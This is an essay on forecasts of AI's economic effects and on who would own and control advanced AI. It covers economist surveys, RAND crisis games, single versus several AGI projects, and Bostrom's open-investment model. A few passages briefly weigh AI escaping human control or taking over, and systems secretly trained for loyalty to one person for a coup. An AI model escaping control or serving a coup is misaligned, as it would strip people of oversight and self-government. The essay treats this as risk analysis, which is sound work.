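Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put such questions about the US economy to 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Its three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

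- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as able to do these things only if it could do them as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios leave open how many firms would use it, so respondents had to judge for themselves how widely it would spread.

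On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

### Forecasts for 2050

| Median economist's forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation (62.6% in 2025) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
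| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Labour share (55.5% in 2025) | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income ($80,610 in 2023) | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The moderate figure for it comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, which reproduces the study's forecasts.

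Growth of 3.5% a year would be high but not new. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the US economy last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. A rate of 3.5% is also far below the 15% a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The economists most often said they were cautious because new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

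The economists expected the gains from rapid progress to go mainly to the rich. The wealthiest tenth of households held 71% of US wealth in 2023. The median economist expected this share to reach 75% by 2050 overall, and 80% under rapid progress. Rapid progress would also make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. Wealth may not grow in step with GDP, but if it did, the top tenth would get the whole increase. The other nine-tenths would own 20% of 125, which is 25, the same amount as 25% of 100 in the overall forecast. Income would also be less evenly shared, with the median household earning only 7% more than in the overall forecast, in an economy 25% larger.

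The difference in participation between slow and rapid progress is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million and call it lost jobs. The reason people stop working matters morally. A clerk who is dismissed at 50 and has given up looking for work lowers the participation rate, and so does a couple whose shares let them retire at 50, but the two cases belong in different cells of the grid.

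| Median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress | Yearly GDP growth | Labour force participation | Wealth of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

AI experts expected faster growth than economists did but a lower median household income, at $95,000, because they thought the labour share would fall to 40%. Under rapid progress, economists expected care and service work to rise from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while the public expected it to fall to 42%. A government that retrains office workers as carers is relying on the economists' forecast.

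### Splitting up the disagreement

In Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. For GDP growth in the five years to 2030, they proceeded as follows:

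1. Each economist gave a middle forecast, a low one (with a 10% chance that growth would be lower) and a high one (with a 10% chance that it would be higher). She did this once for her overall view and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.
2. They had not asked for low and high forecasts under slow and moderate progress, so they treated these as one scenario. They worked out its mean and variance from the economist's overall view, her rapid forecast and the probability she gave to rapid progress.
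3. They combined all the economists' curves into one distribution, as if drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from her curve.
4. They split the variance of this distribution into parts.

If Y is growth and R is the scenario, the first split is:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | R]) + E[Var(Y | R)]

The total variance in the forecasts is the sum of the variance between scenarios, which depends on how far apart their average forecasts are, and the variance that remains once the scenario is fixed. With two scenarios, the variance between them is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the gap between the two average forecasts. Here p is about 0.14 and d is about 1 percentage point, so the variance between scenarios is about 0.12, only about 5% of the total of 2.23.

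Both terms include people's own uncertainty as well as disagreement among them, so Karger and colleagues split each again.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Top tenth's wealth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
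| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For growth, disagreement about outcomes within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3%. Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

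The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because most of them think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth.

An invented example in the study's appendix shows how different the result could be. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4% respectively. The gap d is now more than 5 points, and because the formula squares it, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. Someone who expects rapid AI progress to raise growth to 30% a year would be right, given that belief, to care a great deal about whether it happens. The decomposition describes the views of this group of economists,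 and they could be wrong about d.

### What a set of scenarios should vary

If these economists are roughly right, scenarios that differ only in what AI can do leave out most of the economists' disagreement about who benefits. Such scenarios also leave out most of each economist's own uncertainty, which matters just as much to a planner preparing for what might happen.

Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. At today's population, the ends of that range differ by about 42 million people, almost four times the difference between the median forecasts for slow and rapid progress. A government that plans for rapid progress as a single outcome would miss this difference.

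The planner could instead divide the rapid column by what the economists disagree about, such as how quickly firms adopt AI, how many new jobs appear, and how laws and institutions respond. In one column, capable AI could spread through offices in three years and few new jobs would appear. In another, equally capable AI could take twenty years to spread, and most displaced workers would find other work. The IMF workshop took this approach by keeping AI's abilities the same in both of its scenarios and varying only adoption. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss as a factor because it thought job loss depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes, but the economists' answers are evidence against that decision.

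The scenarios should still differ in AI capability, because it shifts the whole range of outcomes. The economists were less certain about every main outcome under rapid progress. In that scenario, their combined forecasts gave a roughly 14% chance that labor force participation would be below 45% by 2050. Participation that low has no precedent in modern American statistics and would overwhelm most benefit systems.

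### How well the finding holds up

Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides some disagreement about AI, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing. The effect is probably small, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the spread of probabilities suggests that the hidden disagreement amounts to 1 or 2% of the total variance, which would not close the gap between 16.1% and 0.3%.

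More seriously, much of the disagreement may have little to do with capable AI. Of the 16.1 percentage points, 10.5 come from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists may also differ about immigration, trade or ageing. They disagree more about growth in the rapid scenario, where their average forecasts have a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 in the combined scenario. But the rapid scenario contributes less to the total because they consider it unlikely.

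The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2045. Some of the disagreement about participation in 2050 could therefore come from different expectations about AI.

Respondents may also have imagined different versions of the same scenario. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If AI develops that way, AI in 2030 could match the rapid scenario in research and the slow one in housework, and neither set of forecasts would fully apply. Respondents may also have stayed too close to past trends, because the survey prominently displayed historical data next to the questions.

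The sample is another weakness. About 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and only two economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and continent, which made little difference.

AI has also advanced since the survey. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute sent a shorter version to its regular expert panel, which later put its median date for AGI at 2050. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But the two groups forecast similar growth for 2030 under the rapid scenario, at 3.0% and 3.3%. This fits the view that economists can come to expect faster AI progress without expecting much more growth from it, though the groups were different people, so it does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

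A reader who shares the AI Futures Project's expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can keep the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario but change the scenarios' probabilities. With the economists' original probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, their median forecasts for growth in 2050 average about 2.6%, close to the 2.5% they gave directly. With probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, the average is 3.1%. Expecting much faster AI progress therefore raises the overall forecast by only half a percentage point, unless the new evidence also changes what economists expect in each scenario. It might, since an economist who sees AI speed up research within months may doubt that its effects will take decades.

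### Economists and the public on policy

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Five of them would mainly affect who gets income and work.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for up to two years | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of former pay for up to 18 months after automation | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
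| Compute tax: a charge on heavy AI electricity use, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee: a public job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The two groups' forecasts for growth and participation differ only modestly, so those differences can't explain why the public is four times as likely as the economists to support a job guarantee. The economists' forecasts of each policy's effects don't fully explain their own preferences either. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, by one or two percentage points depending on the scenario, yet few supported it. Most supported better unemployment insurance, although they expected it to have no effect on growth or participation. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable. People can therefore agree on what happens in a cell of the grid and still disagree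 sharply about which option is best, because they also care about fairness, cost, security and the proper role of government.

The economists favoured retraining most. Under rapid progress, they expected it to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. That would make up for less than half of the 2.2-point difference forecast between slow and rapid progress that year.

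Karger and colleagues asked respondents what effects each policy would have under rapid progress, but did not specify a scenario when asking whether they supported it. The survey therefore lacks what the grid most needs, which is support for each policy under each scenario. An economist who opposes a basic income because she expects moderate progress might support one if half the country's office jobs disappeared, and the percentages don't show how many respondents would change their answers if the scenario were fixed. Some respondents predicted that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up.

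### RAND's Infinite Potential games

Players in a crisis game have to make decisions, which forecasters don't. Between April 2025 and May 2026, researchers ran 26 such games for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, all about economic and social disruption from AGI. A game usually lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. The players came from three continents and included people who had worked in government or led companies and civic groups, AI policy specialists, and think tank researchers. One scenario was about an economic crisis and the other was about business and civil society.

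The games use RAND's "Day After" method, in which players face a plausible crisis and must work out what it means and how to respond. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to cyberwar in 1995. They ran the cyberwar exercise, about a conflict with Iran, six times in five months and refined the concepts after each round. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier AGI game in which someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

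Players in nearly all 26 games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could respond. They also worried that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. They repeatedly raised the possibility that a few companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture politics. They found no good solution to a dilemma over China, since adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home while slowing down could mean falling behind.

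The worry about tax is well founded, since 84% of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper. But the economists' median forecasts suggest a milder problem than the players feared. In 2050, workers would receive 45% of a $54.7 trillion economy (about $24.6 trillion) under rapid progress, compared with 50% of a $43.7 trillion economy (about $21.9 trillion) in the economists' overall forecast. At unchanged tax rates, labour would therefore bring in more money under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, though a smaller share of GDP. Revenue would shrink only in a worse case, for instance if participation collapsed and growth stayed low. The economists' ranges include such cases, but their medians are far from them.

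The players' warnings are weak evidence that mass displacement will happen, because the games started from the assumption that AGI was already causing a crisis. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report, describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Agreement across the 26 games is also weaker evidence than agreement across 26 independent studies, since every game used the same method and one of two scenarios. An internal AI tool summarised the notes, which RAND staff then checked, and RAND's published findings do not include counts of how many players held each view.

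Games are better than forecasts at revealing which tools a government lacks. An economist can forecast that participation will fall to 55% without asking which office would notice first, or whether it could legally pay anyone before the legislature met. A player acting as a minister has to face both questions within the hour. RAND therefore recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to begin when displacement passes a set threshold. Because the trigger is job losses rather than what AI can do, the government could prepare without first settling the economists' dispute. But the threshold would have to count people who are never hired, or the plan would miss the young bookkeepers on the slow path.

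## Who controls and owns advanced AI under each path

The players in RAND's games worried about the power of AI companies as well as jobs, and an evaluation grid that records only income would leave out that power. Income is the money a person receives in pay, profits and transfers. Ownership is a legal claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Control is the power to decide what an AI system will do and who may use it. Access is the ability to use the system at an affordable price.

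People can have some of these four benefits without the others. Suppose a company sells an excellent AI doctor to anyone in the world for a dollar a month, and its three founders own every share. Nearly everyone has access, and people in villages without a clinic live longer because of it, but the villagers own none of the company and have no control over it. The founders could triple the price or withdraw the service from a country after a dispute with its government. Now suppose a teachers' pension fund owns a fifth of a company that sells AI only to the army. The teachers receive income from a system they cannot use. A government can also control a company without owning any of it, for instance by forbidding it to release a product.

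### One project or several

The Centre for Future Generations sorts its scenarios by two variables, and centralisation is the one that most directly affects control and access. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) a rough research note. The note examines what would change if the United States and its allies had a single AGI project instead of competing companies. The government would have to merge the companies' projects or shut down all but one.

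Competition gives companies a reason to hurry, so they may skimp on safety tests. A single Western project would have no Western rival, which would benefit anyone a badly tested system could harm. Forethought expects this benefit to be modest, because teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain competing companies. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

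The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would let it slow down later, when it most needs time for testing. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48. If pooling cuts the American time to 30 months, the lead grows from 12 months to 18. But if China merges its own projects in response and also saves six months, the lead returns to 12 months and both countries reach AGI six months sooner. Workers and legislatures everywhere, including in countries that had no say in either merger, would have six months less to prepare.

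Forethought adds that bureaucracy could slow a single project, and that a project created to beat China might be politically hard to pause, even with a long lead. China might also try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, in which case the Taiwanese would suffer much of the harm from an American decision. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites funding proposals for the Foresight Institute, warns that rival powers that expect one project to take over the world have a reason to attack before it succeeds.

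The second effect is on security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, gets the model without paying to train it. A single project would leave thieves fewer systems to attack and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive. Potential victims of terrorists and criminals would therefore benefit more reliably than an American government trying to stay ahead of China.

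Critics have two good replies on security. First, a thief needs only one copy, so several companies with comparable models are only as secure as the most careless of them. Second, comparing the two arrangements on the same date is misleading. A single project might attract heavy attacks earlier simply because it had stronger AI earlier, and several companies would attract them too once they reached the same level. Still, a national project that openly aims to beat China might provoke more hostility than a company with an equally capable model.

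It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so other people would probably have less access to them. It would also be closer to the government, because a president could give it more attention than each of several projects. The people running the project and the officials around them would gain, while everyone else would bear the risk of those people abusing their position. At worst, someone could secretly train the systems to be loyal to him and use them in a coup.

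A central project could be designed to reduce this danger. Forethought suggests that it could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would give many people access to the models even though few controlled their development. But a government can reverse such a policy, whereas a company in a competitive market loses customers if it keeps its best products to itself.

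Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably bad overall because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well governments manage them. Either a single project or several companies could be the worse option, depending on how accountable the project is and how well the companies are regulated. A planner comparing these scenarios should therefore use at least four columns instead of two, with a well-governed and a badly governed version of each.

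### Objections to the verdict

Whether centralising AI development is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that AI escapes human control, because it hardly matters which humans hold power if AI systems take it from them. Suppose that centralising cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by four percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover is 10%, centralising lowers it by only two points, which doesn't make up for the added risk of dictatorship. If the chance is 50%, centralising lowers it by ten points and is clearly worthwhile. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but they acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. They also doubt that centralising would reduce the risk of takeover much.

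Another objection is that each extra project is another chance to build a disastrous AI. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a disaster, that the others cannot stop it, and that the projects' risks are independent. But companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff, and if all five would fail for the same reason, the chance stays close to 5%. A single project may also train many systems, each with its own chance of going wrong. The argument favours fewer projects, but the difference in risk could be anywhere from zero to 18 percentage points.

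Some critics expect centralisation to slow progress greatly, which would benefit people who want more time. History gives little guidance. The Manhattan Project sped up development of the first atomic bombs, but few people in the West had been working on them before. Progress in nuclear fusion slowed after funding went mainly to one type of large machine, but researchers may also have been waiting for better magnets.

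### Open Global Investment

Even if several companies develop AGI, a handful of people might own them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people worldwide buy shares. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, most likely the United States. Private individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could invest. Even rival powers such as China could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and notes that the present situation already partly resembles his model.

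The host government would set safety standards and could stop the company from releasing a product or developing a stronger one. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could place data centres in several countries so that no single government could seize them all. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would stop if too many of these countries withheld approval. This would give them some control even if they owned no shares.

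Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom illustrates his plan with three classes of share that earn equal profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose the founders keep 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and the public buys the other 99% in the bottom class. The founders would receive 1% of the profits but hold 91% of the votes (1,000 for every 99 the public holds). Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widespread, but a company could adopt the share structure and ignore that advice.

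The main alternatives involve governments more directly.

| Model | Who owns the project | Who makes the decisions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project, like the Manhattan Project | One country | Its government | Its taxpayers |
| "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory | The member countries jointly | The members jointly | The members' taxpayers |
| "Intelsat for AI", after the satellite consortium | Member countries, in proportion to what they invest and use | Members, with votes largely in the same proportion | Members, who expect a return |
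| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders and managers, within the host government's rules | Mostly private investors and existing public funds |

None of the four paths guarantees access to advanced AI. A member of a "CERN for AI" could vote on research and still receive no usable model, and a shareholder in an American company could be unable to buy its product.

Bostrom's main argument against a national project is that it would not be inclusive enough. An American project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's population who are not American. He compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any.

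The comparison shows less than it seems to because it assumes that people would own an AGI company as widely as they own shares in general, though founders and early investors often keep large stakes. It also obscures who gains. An American cleaner with no savings would have a stake only in the national project, while a Norwegian with a pension fund would have one only under open investment. Both arrangements leave most of humanity with almost nothing. Bostrom replies that taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further, but he acknowledges that the host country would by default collect most of those taxes.

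Bostrom argues that international projects would be slow to set up and hard to secure, and that property rights are more reliable than treaties. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which Britain took part. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue. But the government has frozen foreign assets in emergencies, and compensation in money would not have given Britain the technology.

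Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI's uses will probably be mainly commercial. In Forethought's version, the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and other members would have limited influence, which makes American participation more likely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* names two main goals: a monopoly on developing AGI, and safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. This is consistent with the 2024 verdict against centralising, which was about a single Western project, not an international one designed to share power.

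Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises a deeper objection to company ownership. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such an advantage that it effectively governs the world. Companies' rules were not designed for political power, which democratic governments at least have practice in handling. A chief executive whose AI systems obeyed him could ignore the board. Bostrom answers that under open investment any action needs the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a national project needs only the government's.

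Giving both the company and the government a veto is safer than giving only one of them a veto if the people who hold the vetoes are independent of each other. But Bostrom expects that on a fast path the two would need to work unusually closely, perhaps with officials inside the company. The second veto would therefore offer the least protection on the path where an abuse of power would be hardest to undo. On a slow path, courts, legislators and competitors would have more time to intervene, so his case for two vetoes is stronger.

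### People and countries with nothing to invest

Open investment seems to offer little to a farmer with no savings or a government deep in debt. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but he thinks they would probably have even less under an American national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them.

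The comparison with those two alternatives is fair, but it doesn't show that open investment is better than an international project that gives every country a free stake. For that, Bostrom has to rely on the claim that powerful countries would never agree to such a project. He may be right, but then open investment is preferable because it is feasible, not because it is inclusive.

Buying shares on behalf of the poor is also a gamble. Suppose a country of 20 million people spends $100 per person, or $2 billion, on 0.2% of an AI company worth $1 trillion. If the shares rise tenfold, each citizen's stake is worth $1,000. If AI progress stalls and the shares lose 80% of their value, the stake is worth $20, and the country has gone without $100 worth of roads and clinics per person. In the poorest countries, $100 is more than the government spends on each person's health in a year.

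Such shares can still be worth having as insurance, because they pay most in the futures where AI replaces the most labour. But the people who most need this insurance often have no spare money to buy it.

A right to buy shares at the market price does not transfer wealth to the buyer, and the biggest gains go to people who owned the company before its price rose. In the published discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader described turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation. By August 2025, the company was planning a funding round at $170 billion. Ignoring later share issues, an early investor would have made 170 times her money. Someone who invested at $170 billion could match that return only if the company became worth $28.9 trillion, close to a year's output of the US economy.

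The same reader objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for people who the reader believed had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that society should be reluctant to confiscate gains from people who invested under the existing rules, but that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. This allows a good deal of redistribution, but a tax that one government considers fair may look like confiscation to investors, and the plan depends on their trust. Others argue that everyone exposed to the risk is owed a share of the benefits, whether or not they can pay for it.

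Bostrom also considers a future in which AI makes humanity almost unimaginably rich. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. He warns against relying on this, since such wealth may never exist and people's generosity may change. The example mainly shows that how much ownership matters depends on the scenario. It matters more if AI adds only a few per cent to GDP, because one rich person's charity will not then replace the wages of millions.

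### Staged access in autumn 2026

Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict the strongest AI even for its own citizens, because the same system can have civilian and military uses. Companies already make similar choices. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google released their strongest models to selected organisations first, even though both had strong competitors. Competition therefore does not by itself ensure that everyone gets the best systems at the same time.

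The security case for staged access is clearest for software flaws. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or a thief exploit it. If banks and the makers of widely used software get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair many flaws before criminals start looking for them. Many people who never use the model also benefit. For example, when a software company fixes a flaw in a program that 10,000 hospitals use, all of their patients are safer.

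Organisations that the company doesn't select are at a disadvantage. A small accounting firm may lose clients to a large one that has had a better model for three months, and a hospital's custom software may still have flaws that nobody has looked for. Independent researchers cannot check the model's safety before its first users depend on it. Poor countries could be at a particular disadvantage if companies choose partners they already know.

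If models improve slowly, giving selected firms access to a new model three months early is a minor inconvenience to everyone else. If the best model can speed up research or trading many times over, those three months could give the selected firms a lead that others never close. A fairer scheme would choose organisations by how many people their early access protects, and would set a date for wider release. By that standard, a public hospital network or the maker of free security software should come before an investment fund.

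### Countries as beneficiaries

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight scenarios for AGI, defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios that would have large effects, even if they were unlikely.

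| Geopolitical outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The United States and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

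Pavel and colleagues say their scenarios show that the degree of centralisation is crucial to the outcome. But all four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development, so the scenarios alone cannot show this. To matter, centralisation would have to change how likely or how large those outcomes are. Pavel and colleagues do suggest such a difference. With one developer, either the United States or an adversary could gain a large advantage, whereas with several, countries might govern AGI together or non-state groups might become powerful enough to destabilise the world. Centralisation would then raise both what the United States could gain and what it could lose.

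A country's power is also a poor measure of its people's welfare. A strategist could count Anthropic's extreme scenario as an American victory even though American office workers would be worse off.

The scenarios focus on the United States and its adversaries and give no separate outcomes for countries such as Kenya or Brazil. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which considers middle powers, assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. In its model, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. If this is right, a country that falls behind early may never catch up, however well it uses older models. Imam and Temple's work on poorer countries suggests instead that access does little for a country that lacks the capacity to use new knowledge. Access may matter most for military power, while capacity may matter most for living standards.

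Forethought argues that countries outside a leading AGI project should receive major benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project. Yet Forethought would let a coalition of democracies govern the project, partly because moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This reasoning is about how many different moral views influence the future. It is misleading as a measure of who benefits, because the smaller step adds more than seven billion people. Those people could receive income and even access under the coalition's promises, but without control they would have little recourse if the coalition broke its word.

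## Why the path can matter even when the end state is the same

Suppose a coalition of democracies builds AGI and keeps its promises to everyone else. By 2060, every adult in the world has the same income, the same access to AI and an equal vote on how it is used. Now suppose a project run jointly by all countries would have led to the same result. On one view, the two paths are equally good, because a situation is good or bad depending on how people fare in it, and each person fares the same either way.

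If this view is right, an evaluation grid needs to describe only the end states. One objection is that different paths seldom lead to the same end state, so the path matters because it changes the outcome. The other is that the path matters in itself, even when the outcomes are identical. To separate the two, we can hold everyone's situation in 2060 fixed and ask whether there is still a reason to prefer one path.

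The path to an end state can matter in itself because people may not have consented to the risks it involved. The losses people suffer during a transition are another reason, but only against someone who ignores everything that happens before 2060. The cost of redistribution and the danger of lock-in are important for policy, but they don't show that the path matters when the end state is the same.

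### Sharing the gains afterwards

If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it could let companies build whatever technology produces the most and divide the proceeds later. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a case in which this works. If people supply the same amount of labour whatever they earn, taxes and subsidies on wages distort nothing, so the government can choose any division of output between different kinds of worker. Because AI raises total output, the government can make all of them better off.

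The economists Anton Korinek, who also worked on Anthropic's scenarios, and Joseph Stiglitz ask what changes when redistribution is costly. The argument of Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, has four steps:

1. Technologies with similar total output can divide it very differently between workers and owners.
2. Society can influence which technologies companies develop, for example through taxes and research grants.
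3. Taking income from owners and giving it to workers afterwards wastes some of it.
4. A technology that produces a little less but pays workers more can therefore leave society better off.

The cost in the third step includes only what is lost in the transfer, for instance because people avoid the tax or invest less. A transfer of 9% of GDP would have no such cost if every dollar reached the recipients.

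In the model, a planner chooses the technology that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. When transfers are free, she simply maximises output. When they are costly, she keeps adjusting the technology until the following condition holds, which comes from the 2025 version by Korinek and Stiglitz (2025):

change in total output = Σ cᵢ × change in person i's income

Here cᵢ is the share of an extra dollar of tax on person i that is lost. Suppose taxing owners wastes 30 cents of each dollar and nothing else is lost. A new technology gives owners $10 more and costs workers $7, so output rises by $3. This is the break-even point (0.3 × $10 = $3), because a $10 tax on the owners would deliver $7 to the workers and put everyone back where they started. If the workers lost $8 instead, output would still rise by $2, but the planner would reject the technology because taxing away the owners'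 entire gain would not cover the workers' loss.

An earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), contains a simple model of automation that shows what steering costs. Machines do a fraction A of all tasks and people do the rest. With K units of capital and L units of labour, output is

F = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

and owners receive the fraction A of it. With 40 units of capital and 60 of labour, the results are as follows.

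| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

An unregulated market would automate 40% of tasks, which maximises output. Reducing this to 30% costs owners 10.6 and gives workers 8.5, so a fifth of the money is lost. That is better than a tax that wastes 30%. Going from 30% to 20% costs owners another 11.1 and gives workers only 4.5 more, so about 60% is lost, which is much worse than the tax. A sensible planner would therefore reduce automation to about 30% and use the tax for any further redistribution.

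The value of steering also depends on the scenario. Korinek and Stiglitz find that it is greater when social safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall, and beyond a certain point the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Once machines can do almost everything cheaply, wages are so small that no choice of technology can raise them much. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering now to gain time to build other institutions, such as a universal income that grows with non-labour income.

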